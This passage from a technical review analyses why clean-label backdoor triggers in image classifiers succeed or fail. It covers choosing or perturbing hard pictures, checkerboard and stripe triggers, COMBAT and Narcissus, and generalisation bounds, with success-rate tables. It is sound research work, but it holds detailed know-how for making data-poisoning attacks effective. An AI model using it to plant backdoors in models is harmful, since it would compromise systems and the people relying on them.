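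*Gradient Starvation* (2020), a follow-up, shows that a feature's strength also matters. It proves that, for very wide networks trained with a penalty on large weights, when two features of unequal strength are coupled in the training examples, strengthening the stronger one reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. It also proposes penalising large outputs instead of large weights, which keeps the network from becoming very confident and lets it learn the weaker feature as well. If starvation is why clean-label triggers are hard to learn, this penalty should make them easier to learn.

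Networks sometimes learn another feature instead of the class features. In another experiment, Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened all the dogs and darkened all the cats in a set of photographs. A network trained on these photographs classified new ones perfectly when they were altered the same way, but classified only 43.2% of unaltered ones correctly. It had learned to use brightness and almost nothing about cats or dogs. The researchers attribute this to brightness being the most frequent feature, but brightness is also very easy to extract, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

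### Making the class features less useful

Turner and colleagues wanted to avoid wrong labels because they are easy to detect. They poisoned 100 CIFAR-10 images with a dirty-label attack, then measured the loss on every training image using a separate classifier trained on only 1,024 clean images. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 with the highest loss. A high loss means a low p, so the same property that makes relabelled images contribute strongly to learning the trigger also makes them easier to detect.

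They reasoned that a network would learn their corner pattern more readily in a clean-label attack if the class features were less useful. They therefore altered the poisoned pictures so that a network would find them harder to classify but a person would still accept the label. One method used a generative network to blend each picture slightly towards another class. The other used adversarial perturbations, which are small pixel changes calculated to make a separate classifier give the wrong answer.

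| Pictures that carry the trigger | Number | Share of whole training set | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other classes, relabelled | 75 | 0.15% | High |
| Target class, otherwise unaltered | Under 300 | Under 0.6% | Attack ineffective |
| Target class, otherwise unaltered | 1,250 | 2.5% | Above 50% for only one of the ten classes |
| Target class, adversarially perturbed | 75 | 0.15% | Above 50% for half of the classes |

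The attack success rate was higher with 75 images whose class features had been weakened than with 1,250 unaltered images. Larger perturbations raised the rate further, as the competition account predicts, but also made the labels less believable.

The blended pictures were less effective than the perturbed ones, even though both are hard to classify. Turner and colleagues suggest that blending leaves a blurry picture with few clear features, so the network can classify it with only a weak link between trigger and label. A perturbed picture contains features of a wrong class, so the network has to learn a link strong enough to override them. The trigger also has to override features of another class at test time. To check this explanation, they added random noise to the poisoned pictures. A little noise usually made the attack more effective, but a lot made it fail.

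The same thing happens in the logistic example. A picture with no useful features starts with a margin of 0, and its pull drops to 0.018 once the trigger adds 4. A picture whose content points to a wrong class starts with a margin of −4, so the trigger only raises its margin to 0, where its pull is still 0.5.

Turner and colleagues also tracked the loss on the perturbed pictures during training. With the trigger present, it was about as low as the loss on clean pictures, and often lower. When they removed the trigger, the loss stayed high, so the network had not learned to recognise the pictures by their content. This is good evidence that it relied on the trigger. However, the perturbations were designed to fool classifiers, so some of that loss might have remained even if the network had had no trigger to learn.

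Training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of the pictures also raised the attack success rate, as long as the trigger stayed visible in the copies. Turner and colleagues think flipping and cropping make the ordinary task harder, which gives the trigger an advantage.

### The trigger has to be easier than the alternatives

Making a picture harder to classify helps the network learn the trigger only if the trigger is easier to learn than anything else that would reduce the loss. Turner and colleagues assume that it is when they describe the trigger as "easier-to-learn".

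In the logistic example, the factor 1 − p multiplies the update to the weight of every feature in a picture. A hard picture of a bird therefore increases the weight on the trigger, but also on any remaining bird features and on incidental details, such as the shape of a branch, that would let the network memorise the picture. The trigger has an advantage over these other features because it appears in every poisoned picture, so its updates add up, and because a small, high-contrast pattern is easy to detect, so simplicity bias favours it.

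A fainter trigger loses some of this advantage. When Turner and colleagues reduced the strength of the corner pattern from 255 to between 16 and 64, the attack no longer worked with 75 perturbed pictures of dogs, but it did with 300. If the trigger were as hard to learn as a parity of many bits, the attack would presumably fail no matter how weak the class features were, because the network would memorise the pictures before it learned the trigger.

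At the opposite extreme, they poisoned all 5,000 pictures in the target class. The resulting network relied entirely on the trigger and misclassified the whole class when the trigger was absent, much as the network trained on bright dogs and dark cats had relied on brightness. This suggests that the corner pattern is not harder to learn than the features of a bird. In an ordinary clean-label attack it loses because thousands of clean pictures teach the network the class features, and only a few teach it the trigger. (The perturbations had weakened the class features here, so the contest wasn't entirely even.)

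### Choosing hard pictures instead of making them

An attacker can also choose pictures that are already hard to classify and add only the trigger to them. *Wicked Oddities* studies this for an attacker who supplies the data for one class. The attacker sees no data from the other classes and knows nothing about the network or how it will be trained.

The researchers first tested the idea without these restrictions. They ranked the 5,000 pictures in one CIFAR-10 class by a score called EL2N, the distance between the probabilities a network assigns and the correct answer. With two classes, this distance is √2(1 − p), so it ranks pictures by their pull. They then added SIG's stripes to 500 pictures, chosen from the whole class or from only the hardest 70%, 40% or 10%. The ASR rose as the pictures got harder.

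An attacker who can't see the other classes has to estimate difficulty indirectly. The main method in *Wicked Oddities* uses a network already trained on other images to find the pictures that least resemble the rest of their class. Another method trains a classifier to separate the target class from unrelated photographs, then selects the pictures with the highest loss.

The table compares random selection with the main method on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a dataset of 43 kinds of traffic sign. The network is ResNet-18, and 10% of the target class is poisoned.

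| Trigger | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, selected | GTSRB, random | GTSRB, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 45.01% | 91.68% | 5.80% | 10.91% |
| Faint cartoon over the whole picture (Blended) | 37.55% | 52.90% | 41.54% | 47.97% |
| Stripes (SIG) | 60.54% | 80.59% | 48.07% | 57.12% |

Selection helped with all three triggers on both datasets, but much less on traffic signs. The definition of ASR in *Wicked Oddities* doesn't exclude test pictures from the target class, so there may have been no backdoor where ASR was 5.80%. The networks classified about 99% of clean signs correctly, so perhaps even the hardest signs weren't very hard. Easy signs can't be the whole explanation, though, because the other two triggers worked moderately well on the same signs.

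The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that put the *Narcissus* trigger on 25 CIFAR-10 pictures. The attack success rate was 13.06% with easy pictures, 56.16% with random ones and 89.65% with hard ones. The rate with easy pictures was barely above the 10% expected with no backdoor. The trigger and the number of pictures were the same each time, so the difference must come from the choice of pictures.

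Some of these results conflict with Turner and colleagues' finding that a plain corner pattern fails. *Wicked Oddities* put the patch on a random 20% of the target class and got an attack success rate of 78.28% on ResNet-18. Turner and colleagues marked 25% of the target class, and the success rate exceeded 50% for only one class. *Wicked Oddities* tested a single CIFAR-10 class, which may be an easy target, and the two studies also used different networks and training recipes.

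The easiest trigger to learn also depends on the network. With randomly chosen pictures and 10% of the class poisoned, the stripes did best on ResNet-18, but on VGG-19 the patch reached 78.39% and the stripes only 45.54%. Competition with the class features doesn't by itself explain this change in order, since both triggers were used with the same pictures.

### Hard, or merely unusual?

The main method in *Wicked Oddities* selects unusual pictures, which aren't always hard ones. Its score has a correlation of only 0.504 with EL2N, yet selecting by it worked about as well as selecting the pictures with the highest loss on a classifier trained on all ten classes. On CIFAR-10, the unusual pictures gave a higher ASR with the patch (91.68% against 87.62%) and almost the same with the stripes. With Blended they did worse, at 52.90% against 58.20%. (*Wicked Oddities* lists 66.45% for Blended in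 this comparison, but that seems to be its result for twice as many poisoned pictures.)

If only difficulty mattered, we would expect a rough proxy for it to do worse than a more direct measure. The competition account could still hold if unusual pictures are hard because they share few features with the clean pictures in their class, so the rest of the training set does little to help the network learn them. Consistent with this, pictures that differed even from their nearest neighbours worked better than pictures that were far from the class as a whole (82.35% against 74.76%, with random selection at 60.54%).

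Unusual pictures may also help because they are varied. A network trained on the trigger against many kinds of content is less likely to associate it with any one of them. *Diversity Matters* (2026) tested variety in dirty-label attacks. It grouped the candidate pictures into clusters and poisoned the picture nearest the centre of each, which gave the highest average ASR on all three datasets and with both attacks. Reduced competition probably doesn't explain the gain, because every poisoned picture in a dirty-label attack already contradicts its label. The selected pictures were also typical of their clusters rather than unusual. Variety therefore seems to help independently, but the paper left clean-label attacks for future work, so we don't know how much it contributes there.

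Another possibility is that hard pictures work because they resemble other classes. The network would then learn to follow the trigger even when other features suggest a different class, as it must at test time. Turner and colleagues give a similar explanation for why perturbed pictures work better than blurry ones. Research on malware detectors also fits this idea. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) cites earlier work in which harmless programs were more useful to poison if they resembled malware.

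Results for the other selection method in *Wicked Oddities* suggest that the poisoned images have to resemble other classes in the same dataset. Using a classifier trained on many classes of unrelated photographs to choose which traffic signs to poison sometimes gave a lower ASR than choosing them at random. With Blended on VGG-19 and 5% of the class poisoned, the ASR was 16.58%, compared with 24.89% for random selection. A sign that is hard to tell from photographs of animals or furniture may still be easy to tell from other signs.

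*A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) lists three other measures of difficulty: the loss, the gradient's size, and the number of forgetting events, in which the network classifies an example correctly at one step and wrongly at the next. In the logistic example, the loss is −log p and the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, so these two measures would rank pictures almost identically. The same paper criticises earlier research for ignoring how the choice of pictures interacts with the trigger. The CIFAR-10 results above show such an interaction, since selection added 47 points for the patch but only 15 for Blended.

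Forgetting events matter in dirty-label attacks too. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (2022), removing up to 40% of the poisoned pictures barely lowered the ASR, because the network never forgot the removed ones. Some poisoned pictures are therefore nearly redundant even when all their labels are wrong. Counting forgetting events may be less useful outside images. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) examined models that detect defects in code and found no poisoned example with three or more forgetting events, with any type of trigger. Counts this low can't distinguish well between examples.

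### Easy pictures are sometimes enough

Clean-label triggers are easier to learn when they are placed on pictures that are hard to classify, but some triggers work without such pictures. Yang and colleagues added a checkerboard to 20 CIFAR-10 pictures chosen at random from the target class, only 0.4% of that class, and the trigger still worked on nearly every test picture. Tachet des Combes and colleagues' formula would limit a network with 99.99% confidence on its training examples to 51% confidence in the trigger alone, so at least one of the formula's assumptions must be badly wrong for this trigger.

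The most likely one is that the trigger and the class features are equally large. In the logistic example, as in Seddik and Seddik's model with fixed features, the trigger's size τ counts both in training and at test time, so the effect of one training step is proportional to (1 − p)τ². A trigger about 7.4 times as large would make up for the 55-fold difference between the easy bird and the relabelled truck. The network may also learn the checkerboard early, while margins are still close to 0 and correct labels make little difference.

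But τ can't simply be the size of the change in pixel values. Yang and colleagues note that two patterns limited to the same maximum pixel change can differ in how much they stand out from the natural variation between images.

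## Why do some faint full-image patterns work when others of equal strength fail?

Yang and colleagues tested how much the pattern itself matters by comparing eight full-image patterns while keeping everything else the same. For each pattern, they added it to 20 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, changing no colour value by more than 10/255, and trained ResNet-18 on the result. The attack success rate ranged from under 1% to almost 96%.

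| Pattern | What it does to the picture | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Changes every colour value by its own random amount | 0.64% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | Makes each pixel lighter or darker at random | 4.15% |
| Fitted colour pattern | Differs as much as possible from natural variation in CIFAR-10 | 10.23% |
| 2-by-2 blocks | Alternates lighter and darker squares, each two pixels wide | 33.93% |
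| Horizontal stripes | Alternates lighter and darker rows | 58.44% |
| Vertical stripes | Alternates lighter and darker columns | 84.01% |
| Fitted brightness pattern | Like the fitted colour pattern, but red, green and blue change together | 93.48% |
| Checkerboard | Alternates lighter and darker pixels | 95.72% |

Random noise is at a disadvantage because its changes are spread evenly between −10/255 and +10/255. The other patterns change every value by the full 10/255, so the total squared size of their changes is three times as large. Salt-and-pepper noise is therefore a fairer control. Its ASR of 4.15% may mean that the network learned nothing, since even unpoisoned networks assigned 5.20% of test pictures with the checkerboard to the target class. Yang and colleagues don't give this baseline for the other patterns or say whether all 20 pictures received the same random draw. If each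 received a new one, the pictures had no exact pattern in common.

The comparison comes from one group's preprint, released in May 2026, and independent replications are hard to find. Each figure is an average over five training runs, reported without the spread between them. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between 4% and 96%, but the 25-point gap between the two kinds of stripes is harder to judge. The checkerboard succeeded with each of the ten possible target classes, with an ASR between 90.35% and 96.78%.

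### Why alternating pixels should stand out

Neighbouring pixels in natural pictures tend to be alike, so a pattern that makes every pixel differ from its neighbours should be easy to tell apart from ordinary content. Yang and colleagues turn this idea into an optimisation problem. They compare clean pictures with the same pictures after the trigger has been added, and give each picture a score that is a weighted sum of its pixel values. The two groups are well separated if the squared gap between their average scores is large compared with the variance of the scores. With the best possible weights, the separation is

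½ α² δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ,

where α is the trigger strength, Σ is the covariance matrix of natural pictures, and δ is the pattern, with every value between −1 and 1. This is half the square of the trigger's whitened size, which also determines the required strength in Seddik and Seddik's theory.

Yang and colleagues wanted a pattern that didn't require measuring Σ, so they made two simplifying assumptions. They let the pattern change only brightness, with red, green and blue rising and falling together. They also replaced Σ⁻¹ with a simple model of natural pictures in which only adjacent pixels are directly related. The quantity to maximise is then

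λ Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² + β Σ gᵢ²,

where gᵢ is the brightness change at pixel i, again between −1 and 1. The first sum runs over every pair of pixels that are next to each other horizontally or vertically, and the second over every pixel. The constants λ and β are positive.

Each pair contributes at most 4 to the first sum, and contributes 4 only when one pixel is at +1 and the other at −1. Each pixel contributes at most 1 to the second sum. A checkerboard reaches both limits everywhere, because every pixel is at +1 or −1 and its neighbours have the opposite value. The only other pattern that does so is the same checkerboard with light and dark swapped. The answer is therefore the same for any values of λ and β, even if some pairs count for more than others.

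Which pattern scores highest depends on which pixels count as neighbours. If diagonal neighbours are included, no pattern can give every neighbouring pair opposite signs, because at least two of the four pixels in any 2-by-2 square must have the same sign. Stripes then score higher than the checkerboard if a diagonal pair has more than about 52% of the weight of a horizontal or vertical pair.

The fitted brightness pattern supports the choice to leave out diagonal neighbours. Yang and colleagues computed it from the measured covariance of all 50,000 training pictures, without assuming anything about neighbours, and it looked like a checkerboard with some irregularities. Its attack success rate (ASR) was also almost the same as the checkerboard's.

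### Standing out is not enough

The theory correctly picks the best of the eight patterns, but it does badly on the others. A 32-by-32 picture has 1,984 pairs of adjacent pixels. If every pair counts equally, the first sum (without λ) has the following values.

| Pattern | Sum of squared neighbour differences | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 7,936 | 95.72% |
| Vertical stripes | 3,968 | 84.01% |
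| Horizontal stripes | 3,968 | 58.44% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | about 3,968 | 4.15% |
| 2-by-2 blocks | 3,840 | 33.93% |

Four of these patterns have almost the same sum, and the second sum is identical for all five. Yet the success rates of those four range from 4% to 84%, so a pattern's success doesn't depend only on this measure of how much it stands out.

The obvious alternative model of natural pictures makes the problem worse, though another model might separate the patterns that work from those that fail. In this alternative, we compare each pixel with the average of its four neighbours, which amounts to assuming that fine detail is even rarer in natural pictures. Away from the edges, the average squared difference is 4 for the checkerboard, 1 for stripes and blocks, and 1.25 for salt-and-pepper noise. By this measure, the noise stands out more than the stripes, even though the network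 barely responded to the noise.

The fitted colour pattern is an even clearer problem for the theory. Yang and colleagues computed it from the same measured covariance as the brightness version, but let red, green and blue vary separately. The search still included every brightness pattern, so the best colour pattern must stand out at least as much as the best brightness one. The search isn't guaranteed to find the best pattern, but it started from the direction in which the pictures vary least. The fitted colour pattern's ASR was only 10.23%, against 93.48% for the brightness version.

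Yang and colleagues expected something like this, which is why they restricted the checkerboard to brightness. They argue that natural pictures consist mainly of large-scale variation in brightness, and that an unusual colour pattern may not give networks a stable cue. The colour pattern might also have failed because it was irregular. A regular checkerboard in which red rises wherever green falls would help separate these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one.

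Flynn and colleagues found instead that low-variance triggers worked best on ResNet-18, but the experiments differed. Flynn and colleagues used a dirty-label attack on 5% of the training set, which pushes a network to learn a difficult pattern much more strongly than 20 correctly labelled pictures do. Yang and colleagues also pushed every value of their fitted pattern to full strength, which moves it away from the exact direction of least variance. The two results are compatible if low variance helps when many images are poisoned but can't make up for a pattern that the network is slow to detect.

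Older experiments show that convolutional networks detect some patterns more readily than others that stand out equally well. In *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) made 32-by-32 greyscale pictures from random noise and one regular wave pattern. They added the wave to pictures in one class and subtracted it from those in the other. They also removed any noise that resembled the wave, so neither class had any natural variation in the wave's direction, and every wave stood out perfectly by the whitened-size measure.

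They repeated this with waves of many different spacings and orientations, using 10,000 training pictures each time. Most networks fitted nearly all the training pictures, but they classified new pictures well for only some waves. A simple logistic regression did better. Even when there was little noise, some waves took much longer to learn.

Much of the difference in performance between waves came from pooling layers, which shrink a picture inside the network by merging neighbouring values. Averaging neighbours weakens closely spaced waves. Keeping fewer points also makes some waves look identical, so noise from one mixes with the signal from another. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the pooling layers, the networks performed about equally well on all the waves.

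They then used only untrained networks with random weights to rank directions by how strongly each network favours them. To test whether the ranking matters for real pictures, they added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 training picture that perfectly predicted its class. ResNet-18 relied on the pattern and did badly on ordinary test pictures when the pattern lay along directions the network favours. It largely ignored patterns along directions near the end of the ranking and learned the class features instead.

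A follow-up, *A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning* (2021), reports that networks seem to prefer features in favoured directions even when they separate the classes by a smaller margin. So how easily a network learns a pattern depends partly on the network's design. The checkerboard may lie along a direction that ResNet-18 favours and the fitted colour pattern along one it doesn't, but Yang and colleagues didn't measure this.

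### Repetition and shared filters

Regular repetition may explain much of what the neighbour sum leaves out. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so one filter can detect a repeating trigger at every position, whereas an irregular pattern differs from one position to the next.

Suppose that a 3-by-3 filter copies the signs from one piece of a checkerboard. When the filter lies on a matching piece, all nine products are positive and add up to 9. One pixel to the side, every sign is reversed and they add up to −9. The ReLU step turns the negative responses into zeros, so the average response over the whole picture is 4.5. (Without this step, the positive and negative responses would cancel out.)

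A filter copied from one spot in salt-and-pepper noise also gives 9 at that spot, but elsewhere the products mostly cancel. Its average after ReLU is about 1.2, compared with 4.5 for stripes and 2 for the 2-by-2 blocks. These averages rank the noise last and the blocks next to last, as in the experiment. They don't explain why the checkerboard beat the stripes, which have half its neighbour contrast. Neither measure explains why vertical stripes did better than horizontal ones.

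Data augmentation during training could add to the effect. Yang and colleagues used standard spatial augmentation, which on CIFAR-10 usually means randomly shifting each picture by a few pixels, and sometimes mirroring it, every time it is used in training. The trigger moves with the picture. A checkerboard is still a checkerboard after these changes, though light and dark may be swapped. Salt-and-pepper noise becomes a different pattern when shifted, so the network might train on dozens of versions of it but be tested only on the original. The 2-by-2 blocks are in between, with four versions if we ignore swaps of light and dark.

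Swapping the pattern's light and dark areas in half of the poisoned pictures would defeat a linear classifier, because the two halves would pull its weights in opposite directions. A squared feature like the one in Seddik and Seddik's neuron responds equally to both versions, and a pair of ReLU filters can too.

Regularity alone isn't enough. SIG's stripes are also regular, but they failed with the same number of pictures and at the same strength. Their brightness changes gradually, so neighbouring pixels differ much less than in the checkerboard. A pattern may need both strong contrast between neighbouring pixels and a structure that a few filters can detect.

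This explanation fits the results, but it is untested, and the calculation above ignores both the content of the pictures and everything after the first layer. Two possible tests are to train without shifting and mirroring, and to use a network without shared filters, such as an MLP. In an MLP, a checkerboard should have less of an advantage over noise that stands out just as much.

### What blur does to the checkerboard

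Blurring averages each pixel with its neighbours, so it should affect the checkerboard more than almost any other pattern. Yang and colleagues tried several kinds of blur on CIFAR-10. For each blur, we can use the weights it gives to neighbouring pixels to calculate how much of the checkerboard's contrast remains.

| Blur | Checkerboard contrast left | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95.72% |
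| Gaussian, width 0.5 | 33% | 95.97% |
| Plain average over 3 by 3 pixels | 11% | 65.07% |
| Gaussian, width 2 | 8% | 0.85% |
| Plain average over 5 by 5 pixels | 4% | 1.18% |
| Gaussian, width 1 | 1% | 0.67% |

(The width-2 blur leaves more contrast than the width-1 blur because both use only a 3-by-3 area, over which the wider one is close to a plain average.)

The trigger still worked after losing two-thirds of its contrast, then failed abruptly. The drop between 11% and 8% is surprisingly steep, so those two cases may have differed in more than contrast. On IN-100, where the trigger was stronger and the images larger, the two strongest Gaussian blurs reduced the ASR from 83.76% to between 9% and 13%.

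The networks still classified 88% to 94% of blurred clean pictures correctly, which suggests that they had trained on blurred pictures too. If so, the failure also counts against whitened size as an explanation. Blurring every picture shrinks the trigger and natural fine detail by the same factor, so the trigger stands out from natural variation as much as before, as long as the blur doesn't erase anything completely.

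The penalty on large weights may explain the difference. When it dominates, as in Flynn and colleagues' analysis, the trigger's actual size matters more than natural variation. After the width-1 blur, the checkerboard changes each pixel by less than 0.1/255. A network would need to amplify it about 100 times more to get the same response, and training discourages weights that large. Rounding errors could also hide a change this small.

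### High-frequency patterns and low-frequency functions

The checkerboard's success doesn't contradict spectral bias, the claim that networks learn low frequencies first, because the two involve different kinds of frequency. A pattern's spatial frequency is how quickly its brightness changes from one pixel to the next, and a checkerboard has the highest spatial frequency a picture can hold. Spectral bias concerns how quickly the output of the function a network learns changes as the input changes. Rahaman and colleagues named the effect in a 2019 paper, which Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues cite as an example of networks' preference for simple functions.

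A network can detect a checkerboard with a very simple function. The score for the target class only has to rise as the checkerboard gets stronger, so the function has a low frequency even though the pattern has a high one. A low-frequency pattern can also require a high-frequency function. Suppose the label depended on a picture's overall brightness, with "target" for very dark, medium and very bright pictures and "other" for those in between. Overall brightness has zero spatial frequency, but the network would have to learn an output that goes up and down several times as brightness increases, like the 5-slabs that Shah and colleagues' networks ignored. Spectral bias predicts that the brightness task is the harder one, and gives no reason to expect the checkerboard to be hard to learn.

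Several years before Yang and colleagues, *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) connected backdoors with high spatial frequencies, finding that many triggers leave strong high-frequency traces. A small patch leaves them because it is confined to a small area, and blending two unrelated pictures leaves them because it makes neighbouring pixels less alike, as the checkerboard also does. However, high frequencies could be common in successful triggers simply because patches and blends produce them, whether or not they help a network to learn the trigger.

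Yue, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in Frequency Domain*, went further and claimed that triggers with higher frequencies and greater intensity are easier for networks to learn, though also easier for people to see. The single-pixel checkerboard's advantage over 2-by-2 blocks fits this claim, since halving the size of the squares doubles the frequency. Salt-and-pepper noise fits less well, because it contains all spatial frequencies in equal measure, including many higher than that of the blocks, yet performed much worse than the blocks.

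Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' results also count against a simple rule that higher-frequency patterns are easier or harder to learn. The networks' accuracy didn't rise or fall steadily with the frequency of the wave, and the patterns that ResNet-18 favoured most were mixtures of several separate frequencies. The ranking of patterns also differed between network designs. Patterns with a high spatial frequency are unusual in natural pictures, but whether a network can use them depends on its design.

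### Convolutional networks and transformers

Yang and colleagues tested the checkerboard on six kinds of network, all trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned pictures.

| Network | Type | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Convolutional | 95.53% | 98.83% |
| ResNet-18 | Convolutional | 94.55% | 95.72% |
| VGG16 | Convolutional | 93.06% | 92.13% |
| MobileNetV3 | Convolutional | 92.67% | 89.09% |
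| CCT | Transformer with convolutional first layers | 88.35% | 50.23% |
| ViT-Small | Transformer | 83.81% | 35.77% |

The two transformers learned the trigger much less well. They also did worse on the ordinary task, and the six networks rank in the same order on both. This fits Yang and colleagues' suggestion that CIFAR-10 is too small for transformers to learn anything well from scratch, but it could equally mean that convolutional filters help with both tasks.

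Results for pretrained networks favour the shortage of data as the explanation. Yang and colleagues took three networks pretrained on the full ImageNet and fine-tuned all their weights on IN-100, with 520 poisoned pictures and a strength of 16/255. The ASR was 82.13% for ResNet-50, 84.51% for ConvNeXt-S, another convolutional network, and 79.21% for Swin-T, a transformer. The gap between the transformer and the convolutional networks was therefore about 3 to 5 points, down from dozens. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the dataset, the budget and the kind of transformer also changed. Swin-T processes pictures in small local windows, which makes it more like a convolutional network than ViT-Small is. Still, at least some transformers can evidently learn a checkerboard.

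Repetition should help vision transformers too, because a transformer applies the same weights to every patch when it first processes an image, and a checkerboard looks the same in every patch if the patches are an even number of pixels wide. Yang and colleagues compared the eight patterns only on ResNet-18, so we don't know whether stripes, blocks and noise would rank in the same order on a transformer.

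### The ranking belongs to one budget

A single poisoned picture among CIFAR-10's 50,000 was enough for the checkerboard to reach an ASR of 74.41% on ResNet-18. Raising the pattern's strength to 15/255 at test time increased the ASR on the same networks to 95.87%. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov estimated that dirty-label attacks need at least three poisoned pictures. Their estimate may be higher because they used an irregular random pattern.

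If the checkerboard stands out as much as the theory suggests, it makes some sense that so few poisoned pictures were enough. Clean pictures contain almost no strong pixel-by-pixel alternation, so they do little to determine how a network responds to it, and even one poisoned picture can have a large influence. But the same reasoning would apply to the fitted colour pattern, which failed with 20 poisoned pictures.

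The ranking might change with a larger budget. SIG's smooth stripes rose from 0.36% to 92.5% with 500 poisoned pictures and its designers' published settings. Yang and colleagues didn't test the noise, stripe or fitted colour patterns with larger budgets. Some might catch up with a few hundred pictures, while others might stay near zero because the network memorises the poisoned pictures instead of learning the pattern.

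## What makes a clean-label trigger associate with its target class?

The checkerboard trigger relies only on general properties of natural images. Attackers compute most other clean-label triggers using a stand-in network trained to resemble the one under attack. The designers of these triggers have different explanations for why a network would link a pattern to a class it can already recognise without that pattern.

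A designer can start with a pattern that networks already associate with the target class, so the network has less to learn, or can make the network learn more from each poisoned picture. Some designers instead use a feature that networks can already detect, such as a pair of glasses.

### Patterns that already point towards the target class

*Narcissus* optimises a single pattern on a stand-in network trained on clean data, so that the pattern acts as a strong feature of the target class. Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues point out in *COMBAT* that this is close to an adversarial attack on an unpoisoned network.

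The logistic example suggests that this head start also weakens the training signal for the trigger. Suppose that a new picture of a truck has a margin of −4 for "bird", and that the pattern already adds 3 to the score for "bird" before any poisoning. Training then has to add only 1 more instead of 4. But the pattern also raises the margin of an easy picture of a bird from 4 to 7, so that picture contributes about 20 times less to learning the trigger. This effect is smaller if the network picks up the pattern early in training, before it can recognise birds.

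Huynh and colleagues tested *Narcissus* on CIFAR-10 without a step from the original evaluation that tripled the trigger's strength at test time. The ASR was 89.09% with 2,500 poisoned pictures (half of the target class) and a trigger strength of 10/255, and 47.86% with 25 pictures and a strength of 16/255. The tripling probably explains part of the gap between the success *Narcissus* reported at a similar budget and the 0.53% that Yang and colleagues measured with 20 pictures. Yang and colleagues also used a trigger weaker than 16/255 in training.

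An ASR of 0.53% also means that the pattern had almost no effect on its own, because it would have scored much higher if it could fool networks without poisoning. At a strength of 10/255, the head start was evidently too small to change the network's predictions.

### Learned associations and patterns that fool any network

Huynh and colleagues' own attack, COMBAT, trains a network to generate triggers instead of relying on a theory of which patterns are easy to learn. Training alternates between this generator and a stand-in classifier. The classifier learns from poisoned data, and the generator adjusts its triggers according to how well they work on the classifier. The method assumes that a trigger one network learns easily will also be easy for others to learn.

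At first, the generator produced adversarial patterns that fooled classifiers whether or not their training data had been poisoned. Huynh and colleagues therefore added a penalty for triggers that change a clean classifier's predictions. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 with and without this penalty, for networks trained on clean data and on data with 2,500 poisoned images.

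| Network | No penalty, clean data | No penalty, poisoned data | Penalty, clean data | Penalty, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 91.29% | 94.72% | 6.60% | 97.73% |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.54% | 93.91% | 13.66% | 98.70% |
| VGG13 | 79.81% | 93.17% | 4.61% | 97.10% |

On PreActResNet-18, poisoning contributed about 3 points to the final score of 94.72% and about 91 points to the final score of 97.73%. The network learned almost nothing from poisoning in the first case, which is clear only from the figures for clean data.

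The penalty also raised the final ASR slightly on all three networks, so a clean-label trigger doesn't need a head start, at least when half of the target class carries it. Training the generator and the classifier together gave a higher ASR than training the generator on a fixed, clean classifier, and the advantage was clear when the trigger was weak.

COMBAT's triggers also lack the finest detail, which Huynh and colleagues filtered out for reasons unrelated to learning. The checkerboard consists mainly of such detail. High spatial frequency may help a network learn a trigger from very few pictures, but it isn't necessary when there are thousands.

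Published comparisons often lack a clean-network baseline. Yang and colleagues report one for the checkerboard but not for the attacks they compare it with. When they tried COMBAT with 20 poisoned pictures, its ASR was 6.08%, about the same as the 6.60% that Huynh and colleagues measured with no poisoning. The two studies used different networks and generators, but Yang and colleagues' network probably learned nothing about COMBAT's trigger from the 20 pictures.

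### Triggers designed from a mathematical bound

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, start from a guarantee. A generalisation bound limits how badly a trained model can do on new inputs. Theirs limits the poisoned network's average loss on triggered pictures, when the "correct" answer is the target class. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, restate the bound and its three conditions:

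- **Low confidence.** When target-class pictures carry the trigger, a clean network gives the target class an average probability of at most ε.
- **Matching triggers.** Any given set of trigger patterns is at most λ times as likely on pictures from other classes as on pictures from the target class.
- **Independence from the picture.** Poisoning changes the network's score for the target class by about the same amount whether the network sees the trigger alone or the trigger on a picture. The average gap between the two is at most τ.

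Together these conditions explain how the association can carry over from birds to trucks. If training succeeds, the poisoned network labels the poisoned birds "bird". A clean network would not, because the trigger makes those birds hard to recognise, so the difference must come from poisoning. By the independence condition, this difference depends on the trigger and not on the bird underneath. Pictures of trucks carry similar triggers at test time, so the network's score for "bird" rises for them as well.

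The bound has the form

loss on triggered pictures ≤ λ × O( (L + R)/r + √(ln(1/δ)/(Nr)) + ε + τ + (λ − 1)/λ ),

where L is the loss on the training data, R measures how flexible the network is, r is the poisoned share of the target class, and N is the number of training pictures. O(…) leaves out a constant factor, and δ is roughly the probability that the bound fails.

Dividing by r makes the guarantee weak for small budgets. Twenty pictures from a CIFAR-10 class give r = 0.004, so L and R are multiplied by 250. Even if λ is 1, a training loss of 0.01 then contributes 2.5, ignoring the constant. A loss of 2.5 corresponds to a target-class probability of only 8%, so the bound doesn't guarantee that such an attack will work.

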